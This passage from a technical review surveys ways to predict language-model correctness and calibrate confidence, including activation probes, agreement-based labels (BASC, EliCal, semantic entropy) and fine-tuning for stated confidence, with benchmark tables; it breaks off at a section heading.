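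Some of the decline looks real. On AMC, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.10, compared with 0.07 for TF-IDF, and the test set is large enough for a standard error of about 0.01. AUROC also fell on GSM8K, though that test set had only about 74 failures at high effort. Part of the explanation may be that the probes had fewer failures to learn from. If accuracy on the training questions was similar to accuracy on the test questions, the AMC probe had about 250 training failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. The MATH probe, with 6,000 training questions, would still have had about 480 at high effort. As accuracy rises, mistakes in the answer key or the grading also make up more of the remaining failures, and question difficulty doesn't help predict those.

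Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how hard people find the AMC problems, using the same 640 training questions. The rank correlation hardly changed with reasoning effort (0.84 at low and 0.83 at high), so the activations had not become less informative in general. However, the MATH probe for the DeepSeek reasoning model reached only 0.739, while probes for three other 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training reached between 0.769 and 0.846. High accuracy alone doesn't explain the weak result, because the reasoning model solved 91% of the test problems, about as many as gpt-oss-20b, whose probe did much better. Reasoning training may make success harder to predict in some models. Isolating the effect of reasoning length would require training probes on equal numbers of failures at each effort level, with labels from more than five attempts.

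### Three models on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues obtained less noisy labels by sampling 100 attempts at every question. They tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on two factual datasets, three mathematics datasets and two general exams. One of the exams, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They trained and tested each probe on questions from the same benchmark, and compared it with the model's stated confidence, a probability the model writes after reasoning about how likely it is to answer correctly. The table gives the rank correlation of each method with measured μ.

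| Dataset | Olmo, probe | Olmo, stated | Qwen, probe | Qwen, stated | gpt-oss, probe | gpt-oss, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| AIME | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
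| GPQA | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

For Olmo, the probe was better on every dataset, often by a wide margin. It also had the lowest Brier error against μ on all seven, even after the alternatives were recalibrated with isotonic regression. On MATH, its error was 0.037, compared with 0.050 for recalibrated stated confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had the lowest error on five datasets.

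The exceptions were SimpleQA and GPQA. Qwen3-8B answers only about 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so there is little variation in μ to rank. On GPQA, the probe had only 348 training questions, and its scores had no relation to μ. Its Brier error was 0.157, compared with 0.135 for recalibrated stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly useless for ranking too, but it had the lower error because isotonic regression had pulled it towards the average accuracy, while the probe made confident mistakes.

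The probes' probabilities were fairly well calibrated on the five datasets with more than 1,000 training questions, where ECE was below 0.06 for every model. On AIME and GPQA, ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, though some of that is measurement noise because the test sets have only 90 and 198 questions.

For gpt-oss-20b the result is reversed. Its stated confidence ranked questions better than the probe did on six of the seven datasets and had a lower Brier error on five. The probe had the lower error on TriviaQA (0.103 against 0.120) and SimpleQA (0.026 against 0.189). After recalibration with isotonic regression, stated confidence had the lower error on every dataset except MATH, where the two tied.

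The number of tokens each model generates before stating its confidence probably explains part of this. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. They report that gpt-oss-20b uses about as many tokens as a full response even to give a one-word yes or no about whether it could answer, while the other two models use a single token. With that much reasoning, gpt-oss-20b may work through some of the problem before it reports a number, so its stated confidence would be closer to the result of a trial attempt than to an estimate made before any work. The benchmark can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in training, because it covers only three models and they differ in many ways.

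Yang and colleagues also retrained probes for TriviaQA and GSM8K on labels from ten attempts instead of 100. The errors were nearly the same, as one would expect if variation between questions matters more than sampling noise. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the error was lower with ten attempts (0.086) than with 100 (0.103). Noisier labels should not help, so that difference probably reflects chance or the training settings. Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods on a single dataset could have the same explanation.

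### Trivia and code

Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 60,000 questions from TriviaQA. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token and each question had one answer and one label. Their probes therefore predict success in that setting, where μ is 0 or 1, not the success rate of a model that samples. When a model replied "I don't know" without being told it could, the probe's score tended to be low, which suggests that the probe detects something related to the model's own behaviour.

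The most informative baseline was a logistic regression on text embeddings from OpenAI. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and these came from a separate model that never answered the questions. Within TriviaQA, this baseline did slightly better than the probe. So for questions like those in training, the evaluated model's activations were no more useful for predicting success than another model's embeddings of the questions. The probe did better only on other datasets, three of them factual and one of simple arithmetic.

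Di Cicco studied code, where tests can grade each answer automatically. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made one attempt at each of 444 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and passed 40% of them. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the problems. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that a linear fit on prompt length could predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

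Prompt length is a weak baseline, however. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the AUROC was 0.91 with the probe and 0.86 with TF-IDF. The problems also range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test the benchmark's own difficulty ratings as a predictor. The probe may be detecting difficult kinds of problem, which would help estimate μ but need not involve any information specific to the model.

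For comparison, Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on activations collected while the model was writing its program, and these reached up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. The closeness of 0.88 and 0.90 indicates that much of the information is available before the first token, but it doesn't prove that seeing the answer adds little, because the models and conditions differ.

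### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A probe could predict success because the activations reflect something about this particular model, such as whether it remembers a fact. The activations could also describe the question well enough for the probe to learn which questions are hard. Either explanation would produce the results above. The difference affects whether a probe needs access to the model or another model could make the predictions.

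Each AMC problem also has a human difficulty score, estimated from the results of many students. Probes predicted these scores with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. Human difficulty is an easier target, however, so this gap doesn't show that models represent it better than their own difficulty. TF-IDF, which uses only a problem's wording, predicted human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74 and success rates at no more than 0.47. The human scores are also less noisy than success rates from five attempts because they come from so many students, though noise can explain little of the gap for the Qwen models, which had 50 attempts.

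Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that human and model difficulty diverge as gpt-oss-20b reasons longer. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's prediction of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The model wrote longer traces for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did, so it was not just estimating how students would do. But different language models may struggle with many of the same problems, so a probe that measured difficulty for language models in general would also beat the human scores.

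*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain private information about its own success. If they do, a probe trained on them should predict the model's correctness better than a probe trained on another model's activations for the same questions. The paper compared these probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets and two in mathematics, and found no consistent advantage on the full test sets. With the larger Qwen3-32B added, the difference in AUROC on factual questions ranged from −0.014 to +0.021, and only Gemma's own activations gave a significant gain. Gemma's activations were also the best for predicting the other models' correctness, which suggests that they represent the questions better, not that they contain private information about Gemma's success.

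Such a test could miss real self-knowledge because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that detects from Gemma's activations whether Gemma knows a fact will therefore usually be right about Llama too. To address this, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model retrieving facts. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

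This is good evidence that some private information exists, but the selected questions exaggerate its practical value. Exactly one model is right on each of these questions, so any sign in the outside model's activations that it will succeed is also a sign that the other model will fail, which handicaps the outside probe. The difference was close to zero on the full test sets, and someone who deploys a predictor on all incoming questions should expect a similar result. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a question, without its sentence structure, accounted for a substantial part of the predictive performance on factual datasets and MATH.

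Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole models as predictors in *Generalized Correctness Models* and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Given only an MMLU question, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly with 78.2% accuracy. The similarity of these scores is not very informative, because Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so two predictors that had learned nothing and said "yes" to every question would also have tied at about this accuracy.

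Their other experiments are stronger evidence that a model's record matters more than its identity. They trained one Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight copies, each trained on one model's answers, with the same amount of training. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. Because it saw the answers as well as the questions, its confidence is a post-answer estimate, and the result doesn't establish what a model's activations contain before it answers. It does show that what a predictor learns from one model's mistakes carries over to other models, which fits the high agreement that Ashuach and colleagues measured.

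*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in words. Most of its nine evaluations measure rates of behaviour other than accuracy, such as how often a model gives in to pushback or lies under pressure. When models predicted their own rates from a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record. When models were shown the exact test items, they did about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) as when asked about themselves (0.24).

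One of the nine evaluations does concern ability, specifically which subjects a model finds hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in this evaluation is specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added little to the average results of the other models. Those averages correlated at 0.83 with a model's performance across subjects, while the model's own predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.43. But models may differ more on individual questions than on broad subjects. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, they differed on a fifth of the factual questions.

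A model's activations may still predict its success rate when its stated confidence does not. On MATH, Olmo's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.15 with μ, while a linear probe on the same model's activations reached 0.65. The activations contained much more information about success than the stated confidence did. That information could be private to the model or a good description of the problem.

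## Can agreement between samples replace an answer key?

Labels based on correctness need an answer key, which an expert would usually have to write for questions that users type into a product. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a mathematics tutor that runs on students' phones in many languages, where grading would take experts in each language and curriculum. Agreement labels only require generating several answers from the model and comparing them with each other, so a developer can collect these labels for any log of questions.

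A predictor trained on agreement is a good guide to correctness only where the answers a model repeats tend to be right.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained an early predictor of this kind. For each question they sampled ten responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. A separate model put two responses in the same group if each implied the other. If a share p_k of the responses falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

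H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy is 0 when all ten responses agree and about 2.3 when all ten differ. A split of seven to three gives 0.61. Kossen and colleagues then divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that minimized the variation within each group. They fitted a logistic probe to predict a question's group from the model's activations. They tried activations from the last token of the question and from the end of a response, so the probe could work before or after the model answered.

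The probe outputs the probability that the entropy is high, not the probability that an answer is right. All responses to a question share one label, whether they end in the most common answer or a rare one. Converting the output into confidence that an answer is right would require graded answers.

Kossen and colleagues argued that entropy should be easier to extract from activations than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Their entropy probes generalized to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness, but did worse than methods that sample about ten responses to every new question.

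### Training on a single match

Zollo and colleagues designed BASC, a method that predicts the agreement rate of the particular answer a model has given. It needs only two responses per training question.

1. Sample one response to each unlabelled question, consisting of a reasoning trace and a final answer. This response is the anchor.
2. Sample a second response to the same question independently.
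3. Set the label B to 1 if the two final answers match and to 0 if they don't. In mathematics, the answers must be identical as text. For other questions, a separate model checks whether each answer implies the other.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts B from the model's activations at the last token of the anchor response.
5. On a separate set of questions, fit isotonic regression from the resulting score to B.

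In use, the model answers once, and the predictor converts the activations at the end of that response into a confidence.

A single match is a very noisy label, but it is right on average. Let A be the agreement rate of the anchor's answer. Given the question and the anchor, the second response matches with probability A, so

E[B | question, anchor] = A

A predictor trained on whether sampled answers match learns the average agreement rate among responses it cannot distinguish, just as one trained on graded attempts learns average correctness.

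BASC's confidence is a post-answer estimate, because its input includes the trace and the answer. Zollo and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the method on the question alone. On GSM8K, the average AUROC across nine models fell from 0.694 to 0.576.

Removing the answer from the input also means the predictor can only learn to estimate the probability that two fresh attempts agree, which is Σ_a p_a², where p_a is the share of attempts that end in answer a. Suppose a model is right on 70% of attempts, so μ is 0.7. Two attempts agree about 49% of the time if the model almost never repeats a wrong answer, and 58% of the time if its wrong answers are all the same. An estimate of μ based on matches can therefore be too low, even when the model's most common answer is right.

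### What the guarantee covers

The calibration error bound for isotonic regression on 0/1 outcomes applies directly to the matches. Zollo and colleagues proved that the bound also applies to the agreement rate, even though BASC never measures that rate for any question.

Write s for the reported confidence. The calibration error against a target T is the average gap between s and the mean of T among responses given that confidence:

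CE_T = E|E[T | s] − s|

In any group of responses defined by s, the mean of B equals the mean of A. The two calibration errors are therefore identical, so using single matches instead of measured agreement rates does not change the bound.

For correctness, C, the gap splits into two parts:

E[C | s] − s = E[C − A | s] + (E[A | s] − s)

Taking absolute values and averaging gives

CE_C ≤ CE_A + Δ, where Δ = E|E[C − A | s]|

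More unlabelled questions reduce the bound on CE_A, the error measured against agreement. Unlabelled questions cannot be used to measure Δ, the average gap between accuracy and agreement among answers with the same reported confidence. If answers with confidence 0.9 have an average agreement rate of 0.9 but are right only 70% of the time, they add nothing to CE_A and contribute a gap of 0.2 to Δ.

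The guarantee also does not cover ranking, since reporting the average match rate for every response would satisfy it. Measuring Δ and the quality of the ranking requires experiments with graded answers.

### Results on 36 pairs of model and dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen3, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered mathematics problems from GSM8K and from PolyMath, which covered eight languages. Six also answered factual questions from SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The other three did not reliably follow the answer format on those datasets. This makes 36 model-dataset pairs, with 1,000 questions in each dataset.

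BASC's ECE against correctness averaged 0.083, compared with 0.197 for the model's own token probabilities and 0.268 for stated confidence, even though Zollo and colleagues had chosen the best of ten prompts for eliciting it. BASC's AUROC averaged 0.685 with two responses per training question.

An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, was listed by the ICML 2026 machine learning conference. It used the same general idea but sampled 100 responses to each training question, picked a response that gave the most common answer, and used that answer's share of the samples as the label. It then fitted a ridge regression, followed by isotonic regression, to predict this share. For 400 training questions, this method requires 40,000 responses, compared with 800 for the October 2026 version, which uses two per question.

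The October version also fixes a mismatch between training and use. If a model gave one answer on 70% of attempts and another on 30%, the older method trained only on a response with the first answer, even though the second would still appear 30% of the time in use. BASC draws its anchor at random, so rarer answers appear in training about as often as they do in use. Switching to 0/1 labels also made the isotonic guarantee applicable.

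The older version's published figures use a root-mean-square form of ECE, which gives large gaps more weight. By this measure, the token probabilities had an error of 0.116 on mathematics and 0.315 on factual questions, compared with 0.075 and 0.097 for the method. The models were much less accurate on the factual questions, but their token probabilities stayed high, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lowering confidence to a realistic level.

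The Brier score shows how much the predictor adds beyond matching a model's average accuracy. Predicting each model's average accuracy on a dataset for every question would give an average Brier score of about 0.170 over the 36 pairs, based on the accuracies that Zollo and colleagues report. The older version of the method scored 0.155, about 9% lower. Computing the average accuracy requires graded answers, so getting close to it without any is an achievement. But the predictor separates right from wrong answers only moderately well, as an AUROC of around 0.7 also suggests.

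Graded answers still gave better calibration. Zollo and colleagues used them to fit Platt scaling, the two-parameter curve, to the token probabilities. Platt scaling had a lower root-mean-square calibration error than the older method, at 0.058 on mathematics and 0.073 on factual questions. Its Brier scores were slightly worse, at 0.110 against 0.102 on mathematics and 0.211 against 0.208 on factual questions. Someone who already has a few hundred graded answers can therefore get good calibration from a simple method, though not a better ranking.

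Zollo and colleagues also replaced the reasoning model's activations with those of a separate 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, which read the question and the response. The results were nearly identical on average, so the method can be used with models that are only available through an API. The similarity also fits the evidence from correctness probes that a model's own activations hold little private information about its success.

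Another way to avoid an answer key is to score a reasoning model's responses by the token probabilities its base model assigns to them, since base models tend to be better calibrated. Zollo and colleagues tried this with the Qwen3 models. The AUROC, averaged over the five datasets, was between 0.34 and 0.43 for each model, which means the base models tended to assign lower probabilities to responses with right answers than to those with wrong ones.

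### How closely agreement follows accuracy

BASC is unlikely to predict correctness much better than the agreement rate it learns from. Zollo and colleagues measured that rate directly with 100 samples per question. The table gives averages over the five Qwen3 models. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is the Brier score from using each model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question.

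| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error of agreement (root mean square) | AUROC of agreement | Brier score of agreement | Brier score of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91% | 0.057 | 0.798 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| PolyMath | 85% | 0.098 | 0.876 | 0.101 | 0.117 |
| SciQ | 60% | 0.111 | 0.725 | 0.200 | 0.228 |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 0.076 | 0.841 | 0.151 | 0.219 |
| WebQuestions | 38% | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

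Agreement was a good proxy on TriviaQA, where its Brier score was almost a third lower than that of the average accuracy. On WebQuestions, its Brier score was slightly worse than that of the average accuracy, even with 100 samples. Grading may explain some of the difference. Zollo and colleagues counted a factual answer as right if it contained a listed answer or was contained in one, a rule that can reject a correct answer the key doesn't list. Still, both datasets consist of short factual questions, and a developer without graded answers could not have known that agreement would work well on one and poorly on the other.

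### Repeated and shared errors

The main objection to agreement labels is that a model may repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on nine attempts out of ten and the right answer on the tenth, so its marginal accuracy is 0.1. A perfect predictor of agreement would predict 0.9 after each wrong attempt and 0.1 after the right one. Its Brier score against correctness would be 0.81, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

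If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 90% of samples and one other answer in the remaining 10%, the methods above would all treat the question as one the model can answer. Two attempts match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the semantic entropy is 0.33, about half that of a seven-to-three split. More sampling would only confirm the 90% rate. BASC samples its second answer independently of the first, but both come from the same weights, so a misconception stored in those weights affects both.

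Agreement can still be calibrated when a dataset includes one question like this. Suppose a model's samples split nine to one on each of ten questions, and the most common answer is right on nine of them. The agreement rate of 0.9 is then exactly calibrated, and the average μ is 0.82, the same as the average match rate. Agreement becomes misleading when confident errors are more common than the agreement rate implies.

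In Ding's audit of GPQA Diamond, 48% of GPT-4.1's majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). If agreement were calibrated, at most 20% would be wrong. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had a lower average agreement rate (0.82 against 0.89) but slightly higher majority accuracy (52% against 48%).

The errors also recurred from person to person. The data came from 53 people, who wrote their own prompts and ran overlapping sets of questions. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of the samples were right. Neither unlucky sampling nor one person's wording can easily explain that. However, a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which exaggerates the error rate.

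Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding reordered the four options on 48 questions and checked whether the majority still chose the same content. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across all the orderings on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Free-form questions avoid this problem and make two guesses less likely to match by chance. Zollo and colleagues used only free-form questions, which may be one reason their results look better.

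GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, and Ding's results suggest that reasoning helps. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. But built-in reasoning did not remove the problem in a small test Ding ran on three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Still, the 48% figure should not be applied to stronger models or easier questions, because a model that gets almost all of a benchmark right can't have many confident errors on it.

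Taking the second answer from a different model would avoid errors specific to one model, but Ding's data suggest that this would help only partly. Among questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 out of 14, compared with the 38% expected by chance given each model's habits. GPT-4.1 did the same with Haiku on 10 out of 15 and with Opus on 6 out of 12. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model gave the same majority answer on 48% to 63% of the 46 shared questions, or about 22 to 29. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed, their answer was therefore wrong at least a fifth of the time, and perhaps as much as 45% of the time for Haiku or Sonnet. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that agreement between different companies' models can't replace an answer key on questions this hard.

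### EliCal: agreement first, then a few grades

Ni and colleagues' method, EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), uses agreement for most of the training and correctness only at the end. Unlike BASC, it predicts confidence from the question alone.

The predictor consists of the original language model, with its weights frozen, and two small additions. One is a linear head that converts the final layer's activations at the last token of the question, h, into a confidence:

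s = w·h + b

The other is a set of low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, in all of the network's linear layers. An adapter adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, P and Q:

W′ = W + (α/r)PQ

Here r is the number of columns in P and rows in Q, and α sets the size of the change. Ni and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adapter has about 66,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Because the adapters can change how the network processes a question, they can learn features that a linear probe on the original activations could not use. The original model must still answer without them, so the question goes through the network twice.

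Training has two stages, both with the same squared-error loss:

L = (1/N) Σ (s_i − label_i)²

In the first stage, the model gives one answer by always picking the most likely token, and the label is the share of 20 samples at temperature 1 that agree in meaning with this answer. In the second stage, training continues on a small set of questions with known answers, and the label becomes the share of samples that are right. The final output is therefore an estimate of μ(x).

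Ni and colleagues used roughly 568,000 questions from five factual datasets. They trained the first stage on all of these questions and the second on 1,000 of them. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on test questions from the same five datasets. The averages are weighted by the number of test questions.

| Dataset | Agreement labels only | 1,000 graded questions only | Both (EliCal) | All questions graded, no agreement stage |
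|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.688 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.840 |
| ParaRel | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

With 1,000 graded questions, EliCal reached 98% of the average AUROC from grading all 568,000. This ratio somewhat overstates the result, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, EliCal reached 95% of the full result, while using the same 1,000 graded questions without the agreement stage reached 65%. EliCal's average ECE was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for agreement labels alone and 0.15 for the 1,000 graded questions alone.

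EliCal could have used far fewer samples in its agreement stage. With 2 samples per question instead of 20, its average AUROC was still 0.844. The predictor trained only on these two-sample labels had an AUROC of 0.707, higher than the 0.680 of the two-sample agreement rates themselves. Training on many questions averages out the noise in individual labels, which is also why BASC can work with single matches.

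The benefit of the agreement stage varied between models. With 1,000 graded questions, it raised the average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.833 for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.793 to 0.844 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.749 to 0.795 for Llama-3-8B. Llama's AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA, however, fell from 0.771 to 0.748.

Ni and colleagues chose which training checkpoint to keep by its results on the roughly 38,000 graded test questions. Choosing among a few checkpoints on so many questions probably inflates the scores only slightly, but it means that the experiment as a whole used far more than 1,000 grades. All four models were ordinary chat models answering short factual questions, so EliCal's results don't show whether the same method works for models that write long reasoning traces.

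### How much a small graded set can repair

Grades can correct a predictor's level of confidence or how it ranks questions. The level is easy to correct. If answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 are right only 52% of the time, roughly as with GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA, reporting 0.9 for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.39. Isotonic regression on graded answers would lower the confidence to about 0.52 and the Brier score to 0.25. The confidence is then calibrated, but it is of little use for deciding which of these answers to trust.

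Detecting such a failure takes only about 20 graded answers. If answers with confidence 0.9 were right 90% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain 14 or fewer right answers only about 1% of the time. At an accuracy of 52%, it would usually contain about ten. A developer who relies on agreement labels can therefore check for a large Δ in an afternoon, but measuring a gap of a few percentage points would take hundreds of graded answers at each confidence level.

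Improving the ranking is harder, because recalibration can't reorder the scores. EliCal's second stage can, since it continues to train the adapters and the head. The clearest case is 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the agreement rate measured with 20 samples had an AUROC of only 0.554 on this dataset, barely above chance, so the weak ranking came from agreement itself rather than from the predictor trained on it. This is possibly because many of the questions compare two things, such as which of two films came out first, and a model can consistently pick the wrong one. After the second stage, the predictor's AUROC was 0.821.

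Most of that improvement came from the grades. Training on the 1,000 graded questions alone reached 0.762, although only about 300 of them would have come from this dataset. On TriviaQA, training on the agreement labels alone reached 0.862, and adding the grades raised this by only 0.013. A mixed set of 1,000 graded questions was enough for the predictor to learn that agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy on some kinds of question than on others.

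This kind of repair depends on errors sharing a feature that the predictor can detect. If a model is unreliable on questions that compare dates, a few hundred graded examples can train a predictor to lower its confidence on all of them. But a false belief about one person or event may affect a single question in a million, and the graded set will almost certainly not include it. If the model answers most similar questions correctly and consistently, the predictor will still assign high confidence to the one that the model gets wrong nine times in ten.

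## How is a model fine-tuned to state the number itself?

A probe needs the model's activations, but many commercial models are available only through interfaces that return text. A developer can instead fine-tune the model to write a confidence estimate next to its answer. Users and other programs can then read the estimate in the output.

Models are bad at stating their own accuracy without training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the values they report cluster at a few points on the scale. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) warns that users may unknowingly act on wrong answers when a model doesn't signal low confidence.

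In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed, for what they believe was the first time, that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They divided arithmetic into about 100 types of question, such as additions with a given number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. They labelled each question with GPT-3's accuracy on that type, written as a whole percentage, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the questions, its own answers and these labels.

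This label is the average correctness over a whole type of question, not μ for the question at hand. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Even so, the fine-tuned model's stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of arithmetic. The model seemed to write only percentages that had appeared among its labels, which is a consequence of how ordinary fine-tuning treats numbers.

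### What a loss on number tokens teaches

Suppose the model writes its confidence as a whole percentage, and let q_i be its probability of writing i. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is −log q_i when the label is i. Among training cases that look alike to the model, the loss is lowest when q_i equals the share labelled i. The model therefore learns the distribution of the labels rather than their average. If 60% of these cases are labelled 95 and 40% are labelled 5, the average is 59, but a model that always outputs its most likely token will write 95 every time.

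Labels from single attempts make this worse. If the label is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model would learn to write 100 whenever it is right more than half of the time, just as it would with absolute error. Averaging the labels over several attempts helps with cross-entropy, which is one reason to sample each training question repeatedly.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, changed the loss instead. Once the model has given its answer and begun its confidence statement, their method takes the model's probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

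ℓ = Σ_i q_i (C − i/100)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let m be the average of C among cases that look alike to the model. The average loss over these cases is

Σ_i q_i (m − i/100)² + m(1 − m)

The first term is a weighted average of squared distances from m, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to m. One graded answer per question is therefore enough. Because the model states the number after its answer, the number estimates the correctness of that answer, not μ.

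Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several facts. On test questions from the same dataset, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. Training isn't guaranteed to reach the output that is mathematically best.

### Uncertainty Distillation

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, kept the ordinary loss and put the work into the labels.

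1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions.
2. Merge answers with the same meaning and compute each answer's frequency. For multiple-choice questions, this only requires extracting the chosen option.
3. Use an answer key and isotonic regression to convert frequencies into probabilities of being right.
4. Sort the probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
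5. Fine-tune the model to write an answer followed by its phrase, including a randomly chosen reasoning trace if the samples contain one. The training set includes the right answers and at most one wrong answer per question.

After the third step, the label is the average correctness of all answers with the same frequency, so the target is the correctness of the stated answer. If a model answers 42 on seven of ten attempts and 17 on the other three, the two answers get different labels, although μ is the same for every attempt. But a wrong answer that the model gives on 90% of attempts gets the same label as a right answer that it gives equally often.

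Hager and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B on two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). The table compares the results with those from prompting the original models for their confidence.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
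| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

The ranking improved and accuracy fell in all four cases. Hager and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but eight points for Llama on MMLU is a large loss to accept for a confidence statement. They don't report ECE, because the five phrases have no exact numerical values.

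The recalibration step raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two labels, so the gain probably came from spreading the labels more usefully over the five phrases.

### Self-Calibration

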